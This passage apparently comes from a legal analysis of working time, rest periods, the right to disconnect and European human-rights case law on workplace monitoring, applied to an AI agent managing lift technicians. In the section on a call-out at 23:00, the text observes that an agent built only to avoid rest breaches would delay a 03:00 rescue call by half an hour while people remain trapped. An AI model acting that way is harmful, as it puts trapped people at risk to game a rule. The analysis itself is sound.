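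The drivers' freedom to log off did not defeat their claim, because the court looked at what happened while they were logged in. Drivers could refuse a particular trip, but Uber told them to accept at least 80% of requests, and the app could log them off for ten minutes if they declined several in a row.

Uber's best argument was that a driver can be logged in to several apps at once. It is hard to say that a driver waiting for whichever company calls first is at the disposal of any one of them, and if each had to pay for the wait, he could collect several wages for the same hour. The court accepted that this could matter but said it depended on the evidence. If Uber's share of the London market was so large that drivers could not in practice make themselves available to other operators, they were at Uber's disposal, but if they could wait for its rivals at the same time, the answer might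 differ. The court held that the tribunal had been entitled to find for the drivers on the evidence it heard in 2016.

That answer is sound, but it may change as rival apps grow. A driver who behaves the same way, and whom Uber treats the same way, may then no longer count as being at work while he waits. The Dublin firefighter's taxi work counted against his claim for a similar reason.

### Pay for time logged in

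In March 2021 Uber announced that it would pay its British drivers at least the minimum wage from the moment they accepted a trip. This excluded the time they spent waiting for trips, which the court had just counted as working time, and drivers' unions objected. The effect on drivers' pay depends on how long they wait.

California's Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020, guarantees ride-hailing and delivery drivers 120% of the minimum wage, plus an amount per mile, but only for the time between accepting a job and finishing it. A driver who is logged in for ten hours and has jobs for six of them is guaranteed 7.2 times the hourly minimum wage, plus the mileage amount.

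New York City includes waiting in the price of each trip. Under its first formula for ride-hailing, which took effect in 2019, a driver had to receive at least:

(63.1 cents × miles + 28.7 cents × minutes) ÷ 0.58

The divisor, called the utilisation rate, is the share of working time that drivers across the industry spent with passengers. Dividing by it raises the amount for a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes from $13.34 to $23.00. The extra $9.66 covers the waiting and driving between trips.

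This solves the problem of the driver with several apps open, since only the company that supplies the trip pays, and its payment covers waiting time. But the divisor is an average, so a driver who waits longer than most is underpaid, and a company that puts too many idle cars on the road bears only part of the cost.

New York City let delivery apps choose between paying couriers a minimum for all logged-in time, initially $17.96 an hour (about 30 cents a minute), and paying about 50 cents a minute for trip time alone. The two options cost an app the same if its couriers spend 60% of their logged-in time on deliveries. Some apps responded by limiting when couriers could log in, and in 2024 Uber and Lyft locked ride-hailing drivers out at quiet times. Some locked-out drivers may stay in their cars hoping to get back in, but nobody records that waiting time.

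### The lift firm under American and British rules

An American court would probably treat the technician's standby nights as unpaid apart from the call-outs. She can spend the evening anywhere within 45 minutes of the lifts, and she is called every other night, far less often than the Emporia firefighters were. In a week with one two-hour call-out she works 42 hours, and the two overtime hours earn her three hours' ordinary pay. If all 14 hours of the standby night counted, she would earn 21 hours' ordinary pay. Under the reasoning in Armour, a firm that required her to wait at the depot would have to pay for at least her waking hours.

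In Britain the result would be similar, because the Working Time Regulations follow the EU directive. Individual workers may agree to exceed the weekly limit. British courts still generally follow the Court of Justice's rulings from before 2021 and may take account of later ones. The minimum wage rules separately count time when a worker must be available at or near a workplace, unless she is at home. Uber's drivers waited in their cars where the work was, unlike a worker waiting at home.

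The legal effect of the agent's small requests would depend on which rules applied. Suppose it sends the technician ten questions during a standby night, each taking two minutes to answer. Under federal law those 20 minutes are work, and the interruptions are also a reason to count the whole night, although they are much less disruptive than the Emporia call-outs. In California, if the agent required all 12 technicians to keep their phones on during rest breaks, the firm would owe each of them an extra hour's pay a day even if the agent sent nothing. Over a five-day week, that would be 60 hours' pay in total.

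The British case is the more useful guide for off-duty technicians who receive job offers. As in EU law, technicians remain off duty if they can freely ignore the offers. But if the agent asked them to mark themselves available in an app, kept them near the lifts and cut off those who declined too often, they would be in a similar position to Uber's drivers, and a tribunal could find that they were working from the moment they logged in.

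## Daily rest and the right not to be contacted

Under the reasoning in the Dublin case, a technician who declines all 20 job offers she gets in an evening is still off duty. But the Working Time Directive also entitles her to 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24, and an AI agent that contacts workers at night can easily break that rule.

### Why the hours must be consecutive

The Jaeger case, about a German hospital doctor, also dealt with this requirement. German law at the time let doctors work for about 30 hours at a stretch by adding a night on call to a normal shift, and it counted the quiet parts of the night as rest. The European Court of Justice held that rest must let workers recover and keep fatigue from building up over successive shifts. Workers therefore need several consecutive hours away from work directly after working, because time off that comes several shifts later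 may be too late to prevent harm.

The court also said that an employer who shortens a worker's daily rest owes her consecutive hours of rest afterwards, during which she has no obligation to the employer that could stop her from pursuing her own interests "freely and without interruption". A quiet standby night does not meet this standard, because the technician has to answer the phone. Those hours still count towards her 11 hours of daily rest if the standby restricts her so little that the law treats it as rest.

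Daily and weekly rest are separate entitlements. MÁV-START, the Hungarian state railway, gave a train driver at least 42 hours of weekly rest, well above the EU minimum, but no daily rest when a shift ended just before a weekly rest period or leave. It argued that he lost nothing. The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed (*Daily rest is additional to weekly rest*, 2023). Daily rest lets a worker withdraw after each period of work, while weekly rest serves a different purpose, so extra weekly rest cannot replace daily rest. On that reasoning, the driver was entitled to 11 hours of daily rest followed by 42 hours of weekly rest, or 53 hours in all.

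The directive requires at least 35 hours of uninterrupted weekly rest, and a single call-out can leave a worker without it for a whole weekend. A lift technician who finishes at 16:30 on Friday and starts again at 08:00 on Monday has 63.5 hours off. If she is called out from 22:00 to midnight on Saturday, she has 29.5 hours before the call and 32 after it, both less than 35. Member states may relax this rule by spreading weekly rest over 14 days, or by allowing 24 hours where the organisation of the work justifies it.

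### A call-out at 23:00

The same problem arises on ordinary nights. Suppose the technician on standby finishes her day shift at 16:30 and repairs a lift from 23:00 to 00:30. If her next shift starts at 08:00, she has had 14 hours off, but in two parts of 6.5 and 7.5 hours. Neither part reaches 11 hours, so she has not had her daily rest.

In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 110626*, France's labour minister said in 2011 that the full rest period starts again when a call-out ends, unless the worker had already completed it. Under this rule, the technician could start work at 11:30. A labour ministry circular contained the same rule, but LégiSocial, a French payroll information service, notes that the ministry has not confirmed whether the circular remained in force after a 2016 reform.

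Under that rule, the time of the call makes a large difference:

| Call-out | Rest before the call | Rest from the call to 08:00 | Earliest next start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:00 to 21:00 | 2.5 hours | 11 hours | 08:00 |
| 23:00 to 00:30 | 6.5 hours | 7.5 hours | 11:30 |
| 03:00 to 05:00 | 10.5 hours | 3 hours | 16:00 |
| 03:30 to 05:30 | 11 hours | 2.5 hours | 08:00 |

The firm loses almost all of a technician's next day shift if it calls her at 03:00, but none of it if it calls her at 03:30, because by then she has had her 11 hours of rest in law, though she may have slept for only four. An agent designed only to avoid breaches and keep day shifts staffed would do best to delay a 03:00 call by half an hour, even with people still in the lift. The employer's separate duty to protect health would still apply if the technician had to repair lift machinery at 08:00 while tired.

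### Compensatory rest

Even the 11:30 start probably needs an exception to the ordinary rule. If the 24 hours begin with Monday's shift at 08:00, they end at 08:00 on Tuesday, before the technician has had 11 hours of rest in a row. The European Commission's *Interpretative Communication on Directive 2003/88/EC* (2023) sets out the exceptions. Member states may vary daily rest for work that needs continuity of service, and in cases of accident or imminent risk of accident. Collective agreements may vary it in any sector. A call-out to free people stuck in a lift might justify an exception for imminent risk, but a routine fault in an empty lift would not.

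An employer that relies on an exception normally has to give equivalent compensatory rest. Under Jaeger, the missed hours of rest must be consecutive and come before the next period of work. In the Commission's view, the worker cannot be on standby during those hours, even if the standby would otherwise count as rest. So the lift firm's agent could not keep the technician on standby for emergencies until 11:30 to make up for the hours she misses from the day shift.

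It is less clear how many more hours of rest a worker is due after an interruption. The French approach fits the purpose of the rule better than adding together the rest before and after the call. If the two periods were added, an employer could argue that the technician had 6.5 of her 11 hours before the call and needed only 4.5 more, so she could work again from 05:00. Almost any interrupted night would then satisfy the rule, and the word "consecutive" would mean very little.

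National laws do not all follow Jaeger closely. Under Austrian law, as published in JUSLINE's *§ 12 AZG Ruhezeiten*, a collective agreement may cut daily rest to eight hours if the employer lengthens another daily or weekly rest period within ten days. This is hard to reconcile with a duty to make up the hours before the next shift. The technician's longer rest period of 7.5 hours would be too short even under such an agreement.

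In a French case reported in Entreprendre.Service-Public.fr's *La réparation du non-respect de la durée du repos journalier est automatique* (2024), an employee had gone two years without the 12 hours' rest due between shifts. An appeal court rejected his claim because he had not proved any specific harm, but France's highest civil court ruled that missing the minimum rest was enough to entitle him to compensation.

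### Does a two-minute message restart the clock?

The directive sets no minimum length for an interruption. Suppose the agent sends the 11 off-duty technicians a question at 22:00, and each takes two minutes to answer it. If a reply counts as work that interrupts rest, none of them may start before 09:02 the next day, and the firm loses 11 hours and 22 minutes of labour in total. If it doesn't, they can all start at 08:00. The Court of Justice has not settled whether such a reply interrupts rest.

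Germany's Federal Labour Court partly addressed contact during time off in *5 AZR 349/22* (2023). The case concerned a paramedic with an ambulance service in Schleswig-Holstein who worked some days as a relief. Under a works agreement, the employer could set the time and place of those shifts as late as 20:00 the evening before. At 13:27 on a day off in April 2021, the employer texted him to start at 06:00 the next morning. He phoned at 07:30 that morning to say he was available, but the employer had already called in a colleague. The employer deducted 11 hours from his working-time account. After a similar message that September led to a second deduction and a formal warning, he sued.

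The regional labour court sided with him and outlined what the law firm FGvW called a "right to unavailability". The Federal Labour Court reversed the decision, holding that an employee who knows that the employer will confirm the details of the next day's shift must take note of a text message about it, even in his free time.

The court also held that reading the message did not interrupt his rest. According to the law firm Loschelder (2024), it reasoned that he could choose when to read the message and that reading it took very little time, so he was still free to use his day as he liked. The court applied the test for standby time, which is whether constraints very significantly affect a worker's free time. That choice is open to question, because in the standby cases the test determines whether waiting counts as working time, while any work done counts however short it is. The ruling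 therefore makes sense only if reading a shift notice is not work.

In slides from 2024, the law firm Taylor Wessing takes the view that an employee who answers emails in free time is working and that even the shortest phone call interrupts rest, but that merely carrying a work phone does not count as work. The Federal Labour Court did not mention phone calls in its ruling.

It also left open how much reading is too much. Freshfields' *Aktuelle Rechtsprechung zur Erreichbarkeit von Arbeitnehmern* (2024) suggests a limit of 15 minutes, because German law does not recognise a shorter rest break. The firm would add up the time taken by repeated messages. This is better than judging each message alone, but if each job offer took 15 seconds to read, an agent could still send 59 in one evening and stay under the limit.

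The paramedic's freedom to choose when to read the message is a better safeguard. An agent that gives jobs to whoever replies first takes that freedom away from any technician who wants the work. The ruling also covered only a message the employee had reason to expect, so it excludes most messages an agent might send at 22:00.

### Recording hours to protect rest

Enforcing 11 hours of rest requires knowing when work stopped and started. In CCOO v Deutsche Bank (2019), a Spanish trade union wanted the bank's Spanish subsidiary to record the hours its staff worked each day. Spain's Supreme Court had interpreted national law as requiring a record of overtime only, and the bank's system logged whole-day absences. The Court of Justice held that without a measure of daily hours, workers could not reliably prove that they had worked too long. It also doubted that witness evidence could make up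 for the missing records, since employees may be reluctant to testify against their employer.

The duty to measure each worker's daily working time comes from this judgment. Member states may adapt the system to the sector and the size of the firm, and they may exempt workers who really set their own hours. A German ruling applied the judgment in 2022, and Göhmann's *Newsletter Arbeitsrecht* (2023) then advised that employers could keep the record on paper or leave it to employees.

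A rule meant to keep employers out of workers' evenings obliges them to collect data about workers, and the Court of Justice had already held in 2013 that records of working time are personal data. But the record can be very small. On an ordinary day, the lift firm needs four clock times for each technician: the start and end of the shift and of the lunch break. A call-out adds two more. The firm doesn't need any of the van's 1,020 daily positions to show that a technician had her rest, so it needs another reason to keep them.

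A technician who keeps her own record will probably leave out a 30-second reply, particularly if she fears it will look petty. The agent's log is more reliable. It needs to include only the time of each reply, not when she opened a message, because that would show the employer when she was awake.

### Three kinds of right to disconnect

Rest rules limit work, while a right to disconnect limits contact, or at least the consequences of contact. France, Portugal and Australia each have a different rule on contact.

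France has had a right to disconnect since January 2017, but the law leaves its content to each company. Employers that must negotiate regularly with unions have to cover it in those talks. If the talks fail, the employer must write a charter after consulting staff representatives. The charter might block emails after 19:00 or merely advise people not to answer them. Contacting an employee outside working hours does not by itself turn the time into standby, as the law firm CMS notes in *De la stricte appréciation des temps de travail et d'astreinte*. An AI agent in a French firm therefore has to follow the company's agreement or charter, which may restrict very little.

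Since January 2022, Portugal's labour code has required employers not to contact employees during their rest, except in cases of force majeure. A breach is a serious administrative offence, even if the employee did not object or answer.

Since August 2024, or August 2025 in firms with fewer than 15 employees, employees in Australia may refuse to monitor, read or respond to contact outside working hours unless the refusal is unreasonable. Whether a refusal is unreasonable depends on the reason for the contact, how disruptive it is, any pay for being available, the employee's role, and personal circumstances such as caring for children. If the two sides cannot settle a dispute, the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, can order the employer to stop demanding replies or the employee to stop refusing unreasonably.

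The difference between banning contact and protecting workers who ignore it matters most when an agent never demands an answer. Suppose that at 22:00 an agent sends all 11 off-duty technicians a routine repair job with the note "no need to reply". In Portugal, the message itself is a breach, because a routine repair is not force majeure. In Australia, the agent may send it, but the employer may not punish anyone who ignores it, and if the agent gives those technicians worse shifts afterwards, they have a claim. In France, the answer depends on the company's agreement or charter.

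The Portuguese rule is also the easiest to check, since a message log shows every breach. But it covers messages workers would welcome, too. A technician who would like extra work on a free evening cannot hear about it until the next day, unless the firm lets her look up open jobs herself.

### Whether people manage to disconnect

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) cites a 2022 Eurofound survey in Belgium, France, Italy and Spain. Over 80% of respondents reported being contacted about work outside their contractual hours, and nine in ten of those had responded. France had given employees a right to disconnect five years earlier, and Spain and Italy had also passed laws on the subject. Contact outside working hours was common despite these laws, though the survey did not measure how many people would have replied without them.

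ETUC also cites EU-wide figures from 2019, when 14% of employees reported several such contacts and another 23% reported occasional ones. It concludes that contact has increased since then. That may be true, but the increase cannot be measured by directly comparing a survey of four countries with one of 27.

The evidence that being available outside working hours harms health is stronger for short-term strain than for lasting illness. In a study that Jan Dettmers and colleagues published in 2016, 132 people from 13 organisations kept daily records on four days when they had to be available outside working hours and four when they did not. Of the participants, 51 also gave saliva samples to measure morning levels of the stress hormone cortisol. After evenings when they had to be available, participants started the next day in a worse mood and had a different cortisol response on waking. Losing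 control over their free time partly explained the effect on mood, but not the effect on cortisol.

The study compared each participant with themselves, so gloomier people ending up in on-call jobs can't explain the results. But it covered eight days and did not measure illness. Participants also had to be available, whereas a technician may ignore an offer. If control is what matters, truly optional messages should do less harm than standby, but messages that workers feel they must check could do as much.

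ETUC reports that an analysis of job quality by the European trade unions' research institute linked automated management software to more work at short notice, more work in free time and a worse work-life balance. This does not prove that the software was the cause, since firms with unpredictable work may be more likely to buy it.

### The dispute over an EU law

The EU has no general right to disconnect. The European Parliament asked for a directive to create one in January 2021. Freshfields notes that Parliament also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that an employer accused of dismissing someone for being unreachable would have to prove there was another reason. European unions and employers then spent more than a year negotiating a binding agreement. According to Social Europe's *Calling time on 24/7 work connectivity* (2025), they came close, but the employers' side blocked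 the deal because its members could not agree unanimously.

The Commission consulted employers' organisations and trade unions in 2024 and again from 25 July to 6 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Telework and right to disconnect* (2025). Employers' organisations argue that the EU already limits working hours and protects health at work, and that national law and company agreements can suit each sector better than one European rule. Parts of that argument are sound. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* also says that EU rules already protect working time and health. Freshfields reports that many German companies have adopted their own rules, and that some banks and carmakers switch off their IT systems in the evening.

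A rigid rule would also take away flexibility that some workers value. A father who leaves at 15:00 to collect his children and answers emails at 21:30 already falls short of the 11-hour rest rule if he starts at 08:00 the next day. A ban on contact would also stop his colleagues from writing to him at the only time that suits him.

Unions reply that voluntary arrangements have not worked. In its answer to the second consultation, ETUC (2025) called for minimum requirements in EU legislation. The union confederation CESI argued that a European right would protect employers who respect their staff's time off from being undercut by rivals who demand availability around the clock.

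The employers' argument that existing rules are enough is weaker for AI managers than for human ones, for whom it has some force because most late messages ask for work, which already counts as working time. A message that nobody has to answer is not work and, on the German court's reasoning, does not interrupt rest. An AI agent can send any number of these messages without effort and without clearly breaching the rest rules. This also strengthens CESI's point about competition, because a firm that uses such an agent can seek extra work from its staff every night without paying a manager to stay up.

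The Commission has since included the subject in its consultations on a planned Quality Jobs Act, but ETUC fears that it will be diluted there. How much a new right restricts an agent will depend on its form. With a right to ignore messages, as in Australia, each technician would still have to decide at 22:00 whether it was safe to ignore one. A duty not to contact workers, as in Portugal, would require the firm to make the agent hold the message until morning.

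## When monitoring a worker is proportionate

An AI agent that waits until morning to message a technician can still track the technician's van all evening. Rest rules do not prevent this, because the technician does not have to do anything while the parked van is being tracked. In Europe, the main limit on such tracking is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives everyone the right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence.

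### How Article 8 reaches a private employer

Article 8 was written with the state in mind. It forbids interference "by a public authority" unless the law provides for it and it is necessary in a democratic society for one of several purposes, such as public safety or protecting the rights of others. A lift-repair firm is not a public authority, so a technician's complaint in Strasbourg has to be against the state.

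The European Court of Human Rights has long held that "respect" for private life obliges states to protect people from one another as well as from officials. If an employer dismisses a worker over what it found by monitoring her, and the labour courts uphold the dismissal without properly considering her privacy, the state has broken the Convention. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017).

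The Strasbourg judges ask whether the national courts struck a fair balance, rather than deciding afresh whether the employer went too far. They allow those courts some latitude, known as the margin of appreciation. The margin is wide for workplace monitoring because European countries have no common approach. Only six of the 34 states surveyed for the Bărbulescu case had explicit rules on privacy at work.

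National courts strike the balance by testing whether a measure is proportionate, meaning that it has a legitimate aim and intrudes no further than that aim justifies. Barański and Mirosławski (2025) note in *The Principle of Proportionality* that neither the Convention nor its protocols define proportionality. In practice, the court considers whether the measure can achieve its aim, whether it is necessary, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to the person's rights.

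### Private messages

Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer in Bucharest. At his employer's request, he opened a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it circulated a notice that it had dismissed a colleague for private use of the internet, telephone and photocopier, and that it had a duty to monitor employees' work. Neither the rules nor the notice mentioned that the company might read messages.

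From 5 to 13 July the company recorded his messages in real time. On the last afternoon it asked him to explain his internet use, and he replied that he had used Messenger only for work. Fifty minutes after first asking, it showed him 45 pages of messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. It dismissed him on 1 August.

The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, and in 2016 a Strasbourg chamber of seven judges found no violation, by six votes to one. The Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges, disagreed in September 2017 by 11 votes to six. An employer's instructions, it held, "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". It listed six factors that national courts should consider:

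1. Notice: whether the employer told the worker about the monitoring clearly and in advance.
2. Extent: how far the monitoring intruded. This depends on whether the employer read the content of messages or only recorded their flow, whether it covered all of them, how long it went on, and how many people saw the results.
3. Reasons: whether the employer had legitimate reasons. Reading content requires weightier ones.
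4. Less intrusive means: whether the employer could have achieved its aim without reading the full content.
5. Consequences: what happened to the worker, and whether the employer used the results for the aim it had declared.
6. Safeguards: whether the worker had adequate protection, in particular against an employer reading content without warning.

Workers must also be able to go to a court that can examine how the employer met these criteria.

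The Romanian courts had not established whether Mr Bărbulescu knew about the monitoring before it began. One court had justified the monitoring by citing the risks of damage to computer systems, illegal activity online and leaked trade secrets. The Grand Chamber called these risks theoretical because nothing suggested that he had exposed the company to any of them. Neither court had properly examined less intrusive methods, or considered that dismissal was the harshest penalty available.

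The six dissenting judges thought Romania had protected him adequately. He could have complained to the data protection authority or sued for damages, and he did not challenge the prosecutor's decision to drop his criminal complaint. They also thought the labour courts could count his denial of any private use against him. He did have other remedies, but a worker who loses her job because of monitoring will naturally go to a labour court first, and the majority's approach lets her contest the monitoring there.

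### Cameras in plain view and hidden cameras

In 2011 the dean of the School of Mathematics at the University of Montenegro installed cameras in seven lecture halls to protect people and property and to monitor teaching. The cameras recorded no sound, could not zoom and did not show faces clearly. After two professors complained, the national data protection agency ordered the university to remove the cameras because it found no evidence of danger in the halls and no legal basis for filming to monitor teaching. When the professors sued for compensation, the courts held that a lecture hall is a public place where a teacher has no privacy.

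In *Antović and Mirković v. Montenegro* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights disagreed with the national courts. It reasoned that lecturers form relationships with students in lecture halls. The court had earlier treated covert filming as a considerable intrusion because employees cannot avoid a camera in the place where their contracts require them to work, and it saw no reason to treat open filming differently. It found a violation by four votes to three, according to its press release, *Camera surveillance of lecture halls in Montenegro violated professors’ right to privacy*. Spano, Bianku and Kjølbro (2017), in their *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judge Spano, Bianku and Kjølbro*, denied that filming the lectures interfered with the professors' private life at all.

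In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights considered a case from a supermarket near Barcelona where stock and sales did not match. Monthly losses rose from €7,780 in February 2009 to €24,614 in June, totalling more than €82,000 over the five months. On 15 June the manager installed visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones above the tills, but announced only the visible ones. Within ten days the footage had revealed thefts by staff, and the company dismissed 14 people.

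Spanish law required the employer to tell people about the cameras beforehand. The Spanish courts held that the employer's failure to do so might justify a fine but did not make the surveillance disproportionate. A Strasbourg chamber found a violation in 2018, but the Grand Chamber then found none, by 14 votes to three. It gave weight to the size of the losses, how briefly the surveillance lasted and where it took place. Workers can expect a great deal of privacy in toilets and cloakrooms, a fair amount in a closed office, and much less at a till in front of customers. Only three people had watched the recordings before the staff learned of them, and a warning could have defeated the purpose of the surveillance.

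The judgment does not give employers a general right to film in secret. Notice is one criterion among several, but when an employer gives none, the other safeguards matter more, and only an overriding need to protect significant interests can excuse this. A slight suspicion is not enough. The three dissenters thought that the company should have gone to the police, and that a third party should have to verify a suspicion beforehand, so that an employer cannot justify the filming only afterwards.

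### The tracker in the company car

The case closest to the lift firm's is the European Court of Human Rights' *Florindo de Almeida Vasconcelos Gramaxo v. Portugal* (2022). Mr Gramaxo visited customers for a pharmaceutical company, which let him use its car privately if he paid for the mileage. In 2011 the company fitted GPS devices to its representatives' cars. The devices ran around the clock, and the drivers were not allowed to switch them off. Mr Gramaxo signed a document explaining that the GPS would monitor distances and that discrepancies could lead to disciplinary proceedings.

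The company dismissed him in 2014, accusing him of recording private trips as work, working less than eight hours a day and interfering with the device. The Portuguese appeal court upheld the dismissal but disregarded the data on when he started and stopped work, because national law forbids employers to monitor performance remotely. It relied only on the distances travelled. Four of the seven Strasbourg judges accepted that this had limited the intrusion to what the company needed to control its expenses. They also noted that he had not gone to court when the data protection authority dropped his complaint about the device.

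This reasoning is hard to accept in full. Excluding data from a trial limits what the employer can do with it, but the employer has already collected it. According to LawInside's *Un licenciement fondé sur les données GPS conforme à la CEDH*, the three dissenting judges emphasised that the device had tracked the driver 24 hours a day for three years, including on private trips. Cooperante's *Just more surveillance* (2023) criticised the ruling for its treatment of less invasive means. For example, the driver could note the car's mileage at the start and end of each private trip, but an employer who suspects him of falsifying his mileage has some reason not to rely on his notes.

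National law can be stricter than the Convention. According to act legal's *GPS in Company Vehicles*, the Lisbon Court of Appeal recently reaffirmed that Portugal's ban on monitoring performance remotely restricts employers' use of vehicle location data.

### Records without content

The most recent of these judgments, the European Court of Human Rights' *Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025), applies the Bărbulescu factors to data that contain no messages. A Ukrainian company noticed roaming charges on an employee's work phone on days when its attendance register showed him at work. It obtained 13 months of the phone operator's records, which listed the country, time and duration of each call and the other person's number, and then dismissed him for absence.

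Ukrainian courts at three levels held that the phone records were not the employee's personal data because the company owned the number. The government added that the information was purely technical. The European Court of Human Rights held that a person's presence in a particular country on a particular date, and the identity of the people he calls, are personal data even when his employer pays for the phone. It found a violation because the Ukrainian courts had not fully assessed the Bărbulescu criteria. The judgment became final in February 2026.

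An AI manager works largely with data such as positions, timestamps and reply times. After Guyvan, a national court cannot dismiss a technician's complaint about such data by calling the data technical.

### Tracking the lift vans

If the lift technicians drive their vans home and the trackers never switch off, a tracker that records a position every 30 seconds will record 20,160 a week. About 5,100 of these fall within the technician's shifts, and the other three-quarters show where she spends her evenings and weekends.

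Notice is the easiest factor to satisfy. The firm can tell the technicians in writing, before tracking starts, what the agent records and when. If the agent also measures idle time and uses it to hand out shifts, the notice has to explain that too. The Strasbourg court ruled against Romania in Bărbulescu partly because the national judges overlooked the employer's failure to explain the nature of its monitoring in advance.

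The extent of the tracking is harder to defend. A location reveals less than a message, but the firm tracks every technician around the clock and indefinitely, whereas the Spanish cameras filmed one part of a shop for ten days. A van parked overnight can show who a technician is staying with, and one outside a clinic can suggest an illness. Switching the trackers off outside working hours would remove most of this intrusion.

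The firm has good reasons to monitor its technicians. People stuck in a lift need the nearest free technician, and customers want to know when she will arrive. The firm can also cite its duty to record working time, although that requires only a few clock times a day.

The tracking fails the proportionality test because the firm could use less intrusive means. To find the nearest technician, the agent needs the positions of all 12 vans only when a call comes in. Five urgent calls a day would require 60 positions, but the agent collects 12,240 during the day shift. To tell a customer when help will arrive, it could track one van for one journey. The only use that could justify collecting the remaining positions is checking on the technicians, which is not the reason the firm gave.

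This factor is decisive because the firm can satisfy all the others and still fail it. Better notice, stronger reasons or a complaints procedure would not make the 30-second stream necessary. A complaint to the Strasbourg court could still fail, because in Gramaxo the majority accepted constant tracking once the national court had disregarded the surplus data. A technician's best chance is therefore to persuade her national judge to apply the factor strictly.

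The consequences for the technician would become important if the agent used the stream for discipline. Suppose it detects a van standing still for 25 minutes, finds no job in the schedule and sends the technician a warning. The firm would then be using data collected for dispatch to judge performance, and the court asks whether employers keep to their declared aim. Dismissal would need the strongest justification because it is the harshest consequence.

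The court has mentioned possible safeguards such as informing staff representatives, declaring the measure to an independent body and giving workers a way to complain. At the lift firm, letting technicians switch off the tracker after work would probably protect them more than any of these, since it does not depend on somebody noticing a problem.

### Does notice cure constant monitoring?

The Montenegrin professors won their case even though they knew about the cameras. Telling workers about monitoring removes the deception, but a worker who knows about the camera over her desk still has to work under it.

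The court considers, among other things, whether the worker could reasonably expect privacy. Chatzinikolaou (2017) saw a danger in this, because employers can lower that expectation by announcing that they will monitor everything. The Grand Chamber partly avoided the problem in Bărbulescu by protecting the worker without deciding whether the company's rules had left him any reasonable expectation of privacy. But it did not define how much private life must remain, and in Gramaxo the signed document counted in the employer's favour, so notice still weakens a worker's case.

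It also does not address the strain of being watched. According to the Council of Europe's *Right to Privacy and Data Protection*, intrusive monitoring may breach the European Social Charter, a separate treaty that protects workers' physical and mental health.

Notice of monitoring can also go out of date when the manager is an AI. An agent that can read text in a camera feed today may be able to judge tiredness or mood from the same feed after an upgrade. Staff who agreed to work in a shop with security cameras do not necessarily know that an agent may review the footage and tighten the handbook, as Luna did in San Francisco. If notice must be clear about the nature of the monitoring, the employer has to give new notice whenever the agent starts using old data in a new way.

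### An agent that reads everything and reports little

Suppose the lift firm's agent reads every message the technicians send on the company's system, but alerts a manager only when a message mentions a safety fault. The firm could argue that this intrudes less than a supervisor reading a sample of the messages, because nobody sees a technician's message about her divorce and the court considers how many people have access to the results.

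None of the Strasbourg cases above involved a non-human reader, so the argument is open. It has some force for software that only filters. The European Court of Human Rights noted in López Ribalda that watching a public place with a camera that records nothing does not in itself interfere with private life, and that concerns arise once somebody creates a systematic or permanent record. A program that scans a message for the word "brake" and keeps nothing else is similar to such a camera.

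The argument is much weaker for an AI manager. If the agent keeps what it reads, a manager can later ask it which technicians seem to be looking for another job. Even if no one asks, the agent assigns shifts and evaluates workers, so what it has read about the divorce can affect the rota without anyone seeing it. The number of people with access is a useful measure of intrusion only when a person has to see the information before it can affect the worker. The other measures suggest greater intrusion, because the agent reads the content of all messages, with no time limit.

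Reading everything also affects people who write nothing private. The Council of Europe's *Freedom of Expression; Freedom of Assembly and Association* warns that employers can use data on communications and movements to suppress trade unions. The lift firm could learn of a union meeting without reading any messages if its map showed nine vans parked outside the same hall on a Thursday evening.

### Is efficiency a good enough reason?

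The court accepts that employers have a legitimate interest in "the smooth running of the company" and may check whether employees do their work. Efficiency seems to fall within that interest. But a court must know what monitoring is for to judge whether it goes further than necessary. Efficiency makes this difficult because almost any fact about a technician, including how well she slept, could help a firm run more efficiently.

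The employers whose monitoring was accepted in Strasbourg had narrow aims. The supermarket wanted to find out who was stealing, and the pharmaceutical company wanted to stop paying for private mileage. The judges could tell from each aim which data were relevant, so the Portuguese court could separate data on distances from data on working hours. In Bărbulescu, the Romanian appeal court justified the monitoring by the need to keep the company running smoothly, and the Grand Chamber objected that it had not identified a specific aim that could justify such strict monitoring.

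An employer should therefore be able to cite efficiency as its general interest, but it must also name a particular problem. "Send the nearest free technician to a stuck lift" is specific enough to test, unlike "Improve productivity" or Andon Labs' instruction to Luna to make a profit. This requirement is awkward for firms that use agents, because agents tend to work from a broad goal and decide what information would help.

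### An uncertain and late remedy

Critics of this case law say its results are unpredictable. The Grand Chamber reversed the earlier chamber in both Bărbulescu and López Ribalda, and the other two main cases were each decided by one vote. Barański and Mirosławski cite the view that the court's case-by-case approach makes it hard to turn proportionality into a general principle. Chatzinikolaou adds that under a wide margin of appreciation, states may protect employees too little.

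The results look less random when compared with how the national courts had handled the cases. The waiting times below run from the monitoring to the Strasbourg ruling, except in Gramaxo, where the time runs from the dismissal.

| Case | Monitoring | Did national courts weigh the worker's privacy? | Violation? | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bărbulescu | Chat messages, read in full | Only in general terms | Yes | 10 years |
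| Antović and Mirković | Open cameras in lecture halls | No | Yes | Nearly 7 years |
| López Ribalda | Hidden cameras at tills | Yes | No | 10 years |
| Gramaxo | GPS in a company car | Yes | No | 8 years |
| Guyvan | Phone records | Not fully | Yes | Nearly 11 years |

Whether a state won depended on whether its courts had carefully balanced the competing interests. That is more useful to a government's lawyers than to an employer who wants to know whether a particular tracker is lawful. Two of the employers' measures survived even though one employer had broken national law on notice and the other had tracked a driver at weekends. The Strasbourg judges had to decide only whether the national judges had stayed within their margin of appreciation, not whether they themselves approved of the measures.

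The delay is a more serious objection. One of the five supermarket workers died before the final ruling. Mr Bărbulescu claimed about €260,000 in lost wages and damages but received only €1,365, for his costs, because the court considered the finding of a violation sufficient satisfaction. It is more practical for a technician who wants the tracker off this month to complain to the data protection authority, which can fine her employer.

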